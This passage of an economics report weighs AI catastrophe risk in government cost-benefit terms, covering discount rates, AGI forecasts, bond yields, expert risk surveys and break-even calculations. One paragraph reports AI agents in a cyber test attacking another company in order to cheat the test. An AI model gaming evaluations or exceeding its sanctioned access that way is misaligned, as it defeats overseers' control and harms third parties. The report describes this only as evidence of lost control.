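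The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel, surveyed in April and May, forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a demanding definition: a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

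The panel may be expecting AI to progress too slowly. Its median forecasts for the length of software task AI would be able to complete four times in five by the end of 2026 fell between three and four hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. This evidence concerns near-term benchmarks and doesn't settle how long AI will take to outperform lawyers, managers and accountants at nearly everything they do, which is a large part of what the panel was asked.

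Company leaders also expect AGI sooner than they did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away, and now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments pay attention. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported.

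None of these is a forecast of disaster, which might come years after the milestone or never. But suppose it came in the same year. A benefit due in 2029 keeps 94% of its value at a 2% discount rate and 82% at 7%, so on the early forecasts the choice of rate hardly matters. A benefit due in 2050 keeps 62% at 2% and 20% at 7%, and one due in 2065 keeps 46% and 7%. On the late forecasts, the benefit is worth about three to six times as much at the lower rate.

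An official who is unsure of the date should average the present values rather than the dates, for the same reason that Weitzman averaged them across uncertain discount rates. Suppose the disaster is equally likely to come in 2030 or 2060. The average date is 2045, and at 7% a benefit due then keeps 28% of its value. Averaging the present values for 2030 and 2060 gives 43%, about the same as for a benefit due in 2039. A modest chance of an early disaster therefore makes the calculation less sensitive to the rate than the median date suggests.

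### Where the rate still decides the answer

The disaster in the table happens all at once. People could also lose control of AI gradually, as companies and governments hand over more decisions than they can check, and the harm might continue indefinitely. Suppose this would cost a country $100 billion a year forever, starting 25 years from now. Preventing it would be worth $3.1 trillion today at a 2% discount rate, $1.6 trillion at 3% and $280 billion at 7%. A prevention programme costing $1 trillion would easily pass a cost-benefit test at 2% and fail badly at 7%, even if everyone agreed about the probability.

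Discounting also counts against research whose benefits come late. If $1 billion is spent now on a method that will start to prevent harm in 20 years, the method has to prevent about $1.5 billion of harm to break even at a 2% discount rate, $1.8 billion at 3% and $3.9 billion at 7%.

For AI research, though, the arrival date can matter more than the discount rate, because a method for controlling advanced systems may be of little use if they arrive before it is ready. If such systems have a 10% chance of arriving each year, research that takes 20 years has only a 12% chance of being ready in time. This reduces its expected benefit about as much as adding 10 percentage points to the discount rate would. Someone who accepts Lifland and his colleagues' forecast should prefer work that helps within a year or two at almost any official discount rate. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures,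 the chance of AGI by 2039 is only about one in five, so slower research could well be ready in time.

Whether to act now or wait can also depend on the discount rate. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion whenever the government builds it, and would then prevent an expected $500 million of harm each year. Delaying the project for a year saves $200 million at 2%, $300 million at 3% and $700 million at 7%, because the government could use the money elsewhere in the meantime. The government should therefore build the safeguard now if it discounts at 2% or 3%. At 7% it should wait until the expected harm rises or the cost falls.

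Waiting may also bring information. Freeman and Groom list the option to expand, contract or withdraw from a project among the complications that make a standard discount rate unsuitable for the largest schemes. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled the adoption of a risky technology, with AI in mind, and found that if adoption is irreversible, society should adopt gradually and learn as it goes, as Chow and colleagues summarise. The disasters in the model are not existential, however. The same reasoning favours starting early on safety spending that a government can stop later. If the danger turns out to be small, the government loses a few years' budget, but one that waited and was wrong may be unable to correct the mistake.

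The discount rate matters most once an official puts any value on later generations. If human extinction means losing something of equal value every year forever, the discounted total is 50 times the yearly value at 2%, 33 times at 3% and 14 times at 7%. If the rate is only the 0.1% that Nicholas Stern allowed for pure time preference, the total is 1,000 times the yearly value. Disagreement about the ethics of discounting can therefore change the expected loss as much as disagreement about the probability of disaster.

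### How AI could change the right rate

An AI boom would raise the discount rate, and a disaster that left survivors poor would lower it. An official who thinks both are possible can extend the Ramsey rule by averaging over the outcomes:

value today of £1 in ten years = (1 ÷ 1.005)^10 × average of (1 ÷ C)^μ

The factor 1.005 reflects the Treasury's pure time preference of 0.5%. C is consumption per person in ten years as a multiple of today's, and μ means the same as in the Ramsey rule. If humanity goes extinct, an extra pound is worth nothing. The table gives the yearly discount rate that results from some made-up but not absurd beliefs about the next ten years.

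| Beliefs about the next ten years | Rate if μ is 1 | Rate if μ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| 20% chance of 10% growth, otherwise 2% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| 10% chance that consumption halves, otherwise 2% growth | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 20% chance of 10% growth, 10% chance that consumption halves, otherwise 2% growth | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 3.6% | 5.7% |

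A 10% chance that people end up half as rich lowers the discount rate more than a 20% chance of an extraordinary boom raises it, because an extra pound means far more to people who have lost half of what they had. The risk of extinction raises the rate, as it did in the Treasury's old formula.

The results depend heavily on μ, which sets how much less extra money matters to the rich than to the poor. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth against existential risk, also finds its results "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion. It still concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, even under fairly conservative assumptions.

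Freeman and Groom work through a milder case, with a 2% chance that consumption falls by half over ten years. With μ at 1, this lowers the risk-free rate from about 2.5% to 2.3%. They then compare two projects that each bring in about £100 million in normal times. They discount the first at 3% because it would lose £200 million in the disaster, and the second at 1.65% because it would bring in £500 million. The same reasoning led them to propose a 1.5% rate for pandemic preparedness. They also stress that the effect depends on how long the slump lasts. A short one, like the slump after COVID-19, affects the discounting of only a few years' benefits, but if society recovers slowly, the lower rate applies to many later years too. This would be the case after an AI disaster that permanently damaged institutions.

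American agencies can't act on any of this, because their 3% and 7% don't change with the outlook.

### What interest rates can reveal about AI

Investors face a similar calculation when they decide how much to lend, so market interest rates might reflect what they expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in an online post in January 2023. Someone who expects to be either much richer or dead in 20 years has little reason to save now. People with either expectation lend less and try to borrow more, which raises the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) until lending and borrowing balance. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

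The paper that followed uses the Ramsey rule with pure time preference of 1% and μ equal to 1. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real interest rate of 2%, roughly what rich countries had at the time. Growth of 30%, the paper's definition of a successful transformation, implies 31%. The paper treats interest rates as a better signal than share prices because AI could push shares either way. Faster growth raises companies' profits, but higher interest rates make later profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless.

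They also checked whether real rates have tracked growth, using inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields give the real rate fairly directly. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They describe this as suggestive, since the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap. Forecasts from 89 countries and the effects of unexpected patents support the same relationship. None of this evidence includes growth near 30%.

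Sceptics soon used the argument. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues, as one reason for its estimate, that investors would have pushed up interest rates if such a technology were coming soon.

That goes much too far, because an uncertain prospect moves rates far less than a certain one. If investors see a 20% chance that AI either causes explosive growth or kills everyone within 30 years, and otherwise expect 2% growth, the same formula raises a 30-year real rate by at most about 0.8 percentage points. Even if an extra pound is worthless in those futures, it keeps its usual value in the other 80%. A 50% chance adds about 2.4 points. Ord's 10% over a century adds only about 0.1 points a year, which nobody could detect in bond prices. Low rates in 2023 were good evidence that investors were not certain of a transformation, but weak evidence that they gave it less than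 a 1% chance.

Economic growth might also fail to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and his colleagues accept one version of this objection. If AI produces new goods that people want badly, such as a cure for ageing, extra money may remain very useful to people even as they get richer, so they will keep saving. The same happens if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's. In both cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

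The distribution of the gains could matter more. Workers who fear that AI will replace them have good reason to save in the safest assets, which pushes safe interest rates down even while the economy booms. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, that includes different kinds of household. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that households competing to own wealth before AI arrives could instead push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. If plausible models can disagree about whether AI raises or lowers interest rates, bond yields are a poor way to forecast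 AI.

Real rates have risen since 2023. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds went from roughly 1.5% in January 2023 to about 2.5% by late 2025. British long-term real yields, which were negative at the start of 2022, were around 2% when Freeman and Groom reported in June 2026. The formula above gives a rise of about one point at 30 years if investors go from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a one-in-four chance. But heavier government borrowing and the end of central banks' bond-buying also push yields up, and much of the British rise came in 2022, when inflation surged and central banks raised rates. In a closer test, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. That fits Maresca's second model better than the original argument, though yields would also have fallen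 if investors had expected more from the new models.

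## How much risk a policy must remove to pay for itself

There are no past AI catastrophes to count and bond yields offer little evidence, so an official has to ask people how likely a catastrophe is. Their answers range from zero to more than 50%. Even an accurate answer would not be enough for an appraisal, because the official also has to know how far a particular policy would lower the risk.

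### What researchers and forecasters estimate

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth round of Katja Grace's survey, the longest-running survey of AI researchers. The researchers answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio, reports the main figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the spread of answers from the previous round, in 2023.

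The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, which its expert panel gave in May and June. The institute asked about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work by then.

Several researchers also gave personal estimates of the risk this September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were gambling with everyone's lives. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's estimate, and the Czech SMARTmania article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports those of Neel Nanda and Geoffrey Irving.

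| Who answered | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3%; over three wordings, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
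| The same panel, if progress is rapid | Same | Same | Medians 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Human extinction | Next ten years | Above 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Human extinction | None stated | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Older: AI researchers, 2023 (Kauk) | Extinction or disempowerment, as in the first row | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
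| Older: Joseph Carlsmith, philosopher, 2021 (Shulman and Thornley) | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2070 | Above 10% |

These people were not all estimating the same event. Humanity could lose control of its future without anyone dying, and an analysis that counts only deaths would give that outcome no weight. An analyst would therefore have to subtract part of the 10% in the first row before using it to calculate expected deaths, and nobody knows how much. The missing date is equally a problem, because a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1% a decade, while over thirty years it is about 3.5% a decade.

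Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across the wordings Grace's team used. Respondents are even less consistent about timing. In the 2024 round they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. Many probably had no settled view before the survey.

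The people who reply to these surveys may not be representative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people, heard from 2,052, and kept 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may have been keener to respond, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few staff at the leading companies, since they now publish less. The audience at a public event at Harvard, who had chosen to attend, gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to nearly the same question as the one in the first row (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). Nanda and Irving were interviewed for a series by Palisade Research, a non-profit that recruited people through its own contacts and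 says the sample isn't representative.

AI experts may not be experts on catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so some of the low estimates may reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked about the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, defined by the same 10% death toll. The experts gave a median of 12% and the superforecasters about 2%. Months of argument did little to bring their estimates closer.

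Asking chatbots doesn't make the 10% estimate any firmer, even though their answers are much closer together than the human researchers' answers. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written.

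### What officials do without a number

Circular A-4 includes instructions for benefits that agencies can't quantify. In the formal uncertainty analysis that OMB requires for the largest rules, agencies may take probabilities from expert judgement. If the science is too uncertain even for that, they may describe separate scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The science behind an AI rule could easily be that uncertain.

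When an agency can't quantify an effect that is likely to be important, the circular recommends a "threshold" or break-even analysis. The analyst reports how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, and the reader judges whether the actual benefit is likely to be that large. The Treasury's Green Book has a similar tool, the switching value, which is the value at which one uncertain figure would change the recommendation. The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for rules against terrorism, calculating how many attacks a rule would have to prevent to cover its cost.

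The best-known advocate of the method is Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012. One of his examples is a Department of Transportation rule on rear visibility in cars, whose priced benefits were lower than its costs. Sunstein (2024) says the department went ahead because many of the victims were very young children, for whom the usual value of about $9 million might be too low. Some had been run over by their own parents, who would suffer for the rest of their lives. The department also thought the rule would help disabled and old people, and make parking easier.

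In that case officials knew roughly how many children died each year but were unsure what preventing those deaths was worth. With AI, they have an official value for each death but no count of deaths. Break-even analysis works in both cases because the analyst can solve for whichever figure is missing.

### The break-even formula

For a policy that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe, the missing figure is the cut in risk:

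break-even cut in risk = cost ÷ (VSL × population × share killed × discount factor)

The discount factor, 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t, is the present value of one dollar due when the benefit arrives. The denominator of the break-even calculation is the dollar value per unit of probability that the analyst assigns to small changes in the risk of catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley's upper guess for what AI safety and governance work might cost is $10 billion over a decade. The calculation here uses that figure along with their value of a statistical life of $11.8 million, a US population of 330 million, and a disaster that kills five-ninths of Americans. To be cautious, it counts the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit after ten years, discounted at 7% a year.

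1. $11.8 million × 330 million is about $3.9 quadrillion.
2. Five-ninths of that is about $2.16 quadrillion.
3. Ten years at 7% leaves 51% of it, about $1.1 quadrillion.
4. $10 billion ÷ $1.1 quadrillion is about 0.000009, or 1 in 110,000.

So the programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 110,000. That reduction would prevent about 1,700 American deaths on average, roughly as many as occur on American roads in two weeks.

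The table repeats the calculation with newer figures. The current American rows use the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million and a population of 340 million, and the British rows use £2 million, a population of 69 million and the new 3% rate. Spending 1% of GDP a year means about $306 billion in the United States and £30 billion in Britain. The government pays this at the start of each of ten years, so the later payments are discounted too.

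| Policy | Discount rate | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, US, 2021 values | 7% | 1 in 110,000 |
| $10 billion, US, current values | 7% | 1 in 136,000 |
| $10 billion, US, current values | 3% | 1 in 200,000 |
| £10 billion, UK | 3% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 1% of GDP a year, US | 7% | 1 in 590 |
| 1% of GDP a year, US | 3% | 1 in 740 |
| 1% of GDP a year, UK | 3% | 1 in 220 |

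Britain needs a much larger cut in risk to justify a similar outlay because it places a lower value on preventing each death and has fewer people to protect. A safer AI system benefits everyone in the world, so small countries have an especially good reason to share the cost.

The result for the American $10 billion programme still holds when the other inputs change. If the disaster killed everyone, the programme would need to cut the risk by only 1 in 245,000 to pay for itself. If publication bias has made the official VSL four times too high, the programme would need to cut the risk by 1 in 34,000.

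Whether those cuts are large depends on how much risk there is to remove. Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk over a century is about 1% a decade. To pay for itself, the $10 billion programme at current values and a 7% rate has to remove only about 1/1,400 of that risk, while spending 1% of GDP a year has to remove about a sixth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress forecast, 1% by 2050, is equivalent to about 0.4% a decade. If the disaster killed only the minimum 10% of people, the $10 billion programme would have to remove about one-hundredth of that risk to pay for itself. The larger programme would not pay for itself even if it removed all of the risk. Someone could therefore support the $10 billion programme on almost any of the estimates, but would have to decide which estimate to accept before spending 1% of GDP.

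### Estimating what a policy does

Forecasters have often estimated the risk, but rarely how much a given policy would reduce it. Shulman and Thornley estimate a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points for a package that also covers nuclear war and pandemics. They defend this figure by asking the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and they call this a low bar.

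It may well be low, but the thought experiment only makes the guess easier to picture. An official could do a little better by splitting the guess into steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerously capable systems arrive within ten years, a 10% chance that they then cause a catastrophe without the policy, a 10% chance that the policy reaches the developer who would have caused it, and a 1% chance that the policy then prevents it. These made-up figures multiply to a 1 in 50,000 chance that the policy prevents a catastrophe, which passes the American test. If the last chance is 0.1%, the result is 1 in 500,000 and the policy fails.

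Splitting the estimate into steps lets colleagues see which one to challenge. Here the answer depends mostly on the last step, which researchers can partly study by checking whether a safety test catches a model deliberately trained to misbehave. But an official who splits the estimate may count only one route to success, and a long chain of cautious guesses can make a useful policy look worthless.

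### Whether a guess can justify anything

Most people have no intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and a tenfold error would reverse the result for the $10 billion programme. An official who wanted the money could always claim that the true risk reduction was large enough to justify it. The same calculation would support spending $10 billion against any other disaster that might kill most of humanity, however far-fetched.

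A related complaint is that nobody can check the estimates. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University doubts a common scenario in which an AI system designs a plague. He says that making a pathogen takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one mistake ruins the process. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

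One reasonable reply is that governments already spend money on disasters they have never seen, such as floods higher than any on record. Another is that, although a single forecast of extinction can't be tested in time to be useful, some of the claims it depends on can. In July, according to SMARTmania, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cyber test joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test worked and cheat on it. The incident supports the claim that developers can lose control of their systems. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could kill billions of people, which is the step Xing disputes.

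Passing a break-even test doesn't entitle a programme to funding, because the budget is limited and other programmes pass too. If $10 billion would almost certainly prevent 5,000 deaths from heart disease, the AI programme has to do more good than that. If the heart programme prevented those deaths straight away, the AI programme would need to remove about seven times as much risk as the break-even figure. An official who can defend only "at least 1 in 136,000" should therefore lose the argument, though one with evidence for each step of the estimate might win it.

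### Policies that backfire

A policy could also raise the risk. Strict rules in one country might push developers to another with weaker rules, and a method that makes models easier to steer may also make them more useful, leading companies to build stronger models sooner. A policy therefore has to pass the test on its net reduction in risk.

Suppose a $10 billion policy would either raise or lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, but nobody is sure which. At current American values and a 7% rate, the policy must be at least 54% likely to lower the risk to break even. At 51%, the expected reduction is 1 in 500,000, which is too small to justify the cost. For a policy like this, officials should spend more time on whether it helps than on the size of the effect.

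Experts disagree about whether particular policies would raise or lower risk. Shulman and Thornley accept that this is true even of measures against nuclear war, despite eighty years of experience. Portfolio reports that AI researchers in the 2024 survey split almost evenly on which pace of development would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. But 72% wanted more AI safety research. This is a reason to be more confident that research funding would help than that a slowdown would, although people tend to favour more research in their own field.

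### Fat tails

A probability distribution has a fat tail when the chance of a disaster falls slowly as the disaster gets bigger. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance this decade of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people. If an accident ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely, the expected deaths at each size are 100, then 10, then 1, and the largest disasters add little to the total. If it is only five times less likely, the expected deaths double at each step. Counting disasters that kill up to a billion people, the total is 12,700 expected deaths, and the largest disaster accounts for about half of them.

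The break-even calculation also depends on the most extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. If the $10 billion programme could prevent only a $100 billion loss ten years from now, it would have to lower the chance of that loss by about 20 percentage points to break even, about 27,000 times the reduction it needs if the disaster kills five-ninths of the population. Nearly all of the programme's estimated value therefore comes from preventing mass death, the outcome analysts know least about.

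In Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, the tail makes the sum infinite. As in the extended Ramsey rule, the value of an extra pound to future people depends on the average of (1 ÷ C)^μ, where C is their consumption as a multiple of ours. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C. If Y follows a normal distribution with mean m and a known standard deviation s, the average is finite:

average of (1 ÷ C)^μ = e^(−μm + μ²s²/2)

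Weitzman pointed out that nobody knows s. Estimating it from limited data gives Y a fatter-tailed distribution, Student's t, in which the chance of a terrible Y shrinks only as a power of its size. The value of an extra pound grows exponentially as Y gets worse, faster than the chance shrinks, so the average value is infinite.

Analysts who count only people alive today avoid this result, because the loss can't exceed the VSL multiplied by the population. They still have to estimate the chance of the worst cases, but a small error in that estimate produces only a small error in the answer. The theorem becomes a problem again for anyone who puts no limit on the loss from falling consumption or on the number of future people counted. Even then, it gives little guidance on which policy to choose, because every policy that reduces the risk has an infinite benefit, so officials can't rank them.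 Weitzman took the theorem mainly as a warning against false confidence in cost-benefit results for such disasters.

### Precaution when the probabilities are unknown

Some people would rather not put a probability on AI catastrophe. One alternative is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires governments to restrict an activity until someone proves it safe. Sunstein has long criticised this version because restricting an activity can be risky too. Banning a new medicine, for example, endangers the people it would have cured, so a principle that forbids anything not proven safe would also forbid the ban.

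Cass Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that regulators may follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, when they can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. He limits the rule because it gives absurd advice in ordinary life. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a New Yorker who followed it would turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash.

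AI seems to meet the first two conditions fairly well. Researchers in the same field give estimates from 0% to 70%, which is close to what Sunstein means by unknown probabilities, although many decision theorists would say that anyone who has to act is implicitly betting at some odds. The third condition separates cheap policies from expensive ones, as the break-even table does. The $10 billion programme costs each American about $29 over the decade. Spending 1% of GDP costs about $900 each a year, and Sunstein offers no formula for deciding whether that is too much.

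Maximin also cannot rank AI policies, because it ranks options only by their worst outcomes and no policy on offer would make an AI catastrophe impossible. With or without the programme, the worst case is that everyone dies. To justify the programme, an official has to argue that it makes this outcome less likely, which means using probabilities again, even if only to say which of two is smaller.

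## Published estimates that count only people alive today

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge who also wrote about economics, applied break-even reasoning to huge disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, including a terrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, he put the loss at $1 quadrillion, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That spending covers its cost if the yearly chance of the attack is 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real chance was much higher and concluded that the government was spending too little.

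That doesn't quite follow, because the division assumes that $2 billion removes the whole danger and doesn't show what the next dollar would do. The Reason article adds that Posner ignored intelligence work and medical research, which also protect people from a plague. In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) agreed that each of Posner's risks deserved more effort but found the cost-benefit framework thin and unevenly applied. One sign of this unevenness is that Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion (quoted in Mises Daily), less than his figure for the plague. He also set aside attacks by superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance.

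Two more recent calculations do include AI. Shulman and Thornley, who cite Posner as a precedent, estimated what a package of measures against several catastrophes would be worth to Americans. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modeled how much a country should spend to reduce AI risk alone.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley published their calculation in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access collection. They start with the size of the danger:

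1. Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%.
2. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is 1.85% a decade.
3. A global catastrophe kills at least five of the world's nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the figure to about 1%.

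The package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. That figure allows a margin for error, and the sum of the parts is in a footnote.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences from President Biden's 2023 budget request, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to monitor water and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
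| A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They then value the benefit:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives on average.
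3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted for ten years at 7%, they are worth $646 billion.
5. Counting only the 80% or so of life-years that belong to people already alive leaves $517 billion.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test even if only people alive today count. Several of the assumptions are cautious: the government pays everything at the start, the benefit comes only at the end, and the discount rate is the higher of the two official ones. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

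The 1% risk is not used in the second list. It makes a cut of 0.1 points look modest, since that is only about an eighteenth of the total risk, but the cut still rests on the thought experiment about possible worlds. The margin is also thinner than the 20-to-1 figure implies, because on the cautious values the package fails the cost-benefit test for people alive today if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.08 points. To reach the better estimate of 0.5 points, the package would have to remove more than a quarter of all the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI in ten years, which is a lot to expect from a programme that one country pays for.

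### The AI part of the package

The package spends $10 billion, about 3% of its cost, on AI safety and governance, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's figures. Almost all the money goes to pandemics, so the package could still pass a cost-benefit test if the AI spending achieved nothing. Its benefit-cost ratio is therefore very weak evidence about AI spending.

Shulman and Thornley can also defend the pandemic measures without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 occur about once a century. Given the estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, while the measures cost about $30 billion a year. No similar record exists for AI, so the case for the AI measures depends on the forecasts.

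On the cautious values, the $10 billion breaks even if it removes about 1/680 of Ord's AI risk, roughly twice the share it needs at current values. If it removed an eighteenth, as Shulman and Thornley assume for the whole package, it would return more than 35 times its cost. If it removed a thousandth, its benefits would be worth less than its cost. Most people who work on AI safety would probably call a thousandth pessimistic, but the calculation contains no evidence on whether it is.

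Ord's figure for AI, like the survey answers, covers permanent loss of human control as well as mass death, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the chance that at least five billion people die. They may still understate the deaths, because they count only five-ninths of the population as dying even if a takeover would kill everyone.

### Jones's model

Jones starts from the 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the pandemic, and notes that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as the 0.3% risk from COVID-19. His second figure is the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death if a life is valued at $10 million. Spread over twenty years, that comes to a little over 5% of GDP per person each year. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount to give up for COVID-19. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated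 that people would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

What people would pay to be rid of a risk is only an upper limit on what they should spend, because spending may not remove it. Jones therefore models a person who divides her income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives after a fixed number of years if it arrives at all. She cares only about her own life. She should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would through consumption, and this gives

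s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income she spends on safety, δ is the risk, and V is the value of her remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption, about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). η is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more, and it is the hardest number to find. Jones suggests that 0.01 is a plausible minimum. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

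The full model uses a curve that links spending to risk. In the baseline, the extinction risk is 1% and arrives in ten years. Half of it can't be removed at any price. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the rest, and each further year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains. The first year's GDP therefore cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.75%.

The best choice in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, currently about $4.8 trillion a year, or nearly as much as Americans spend on health care. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time moves the best level of spending between 5.9% and 23.2% of GDP. Adding a future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%.

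Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

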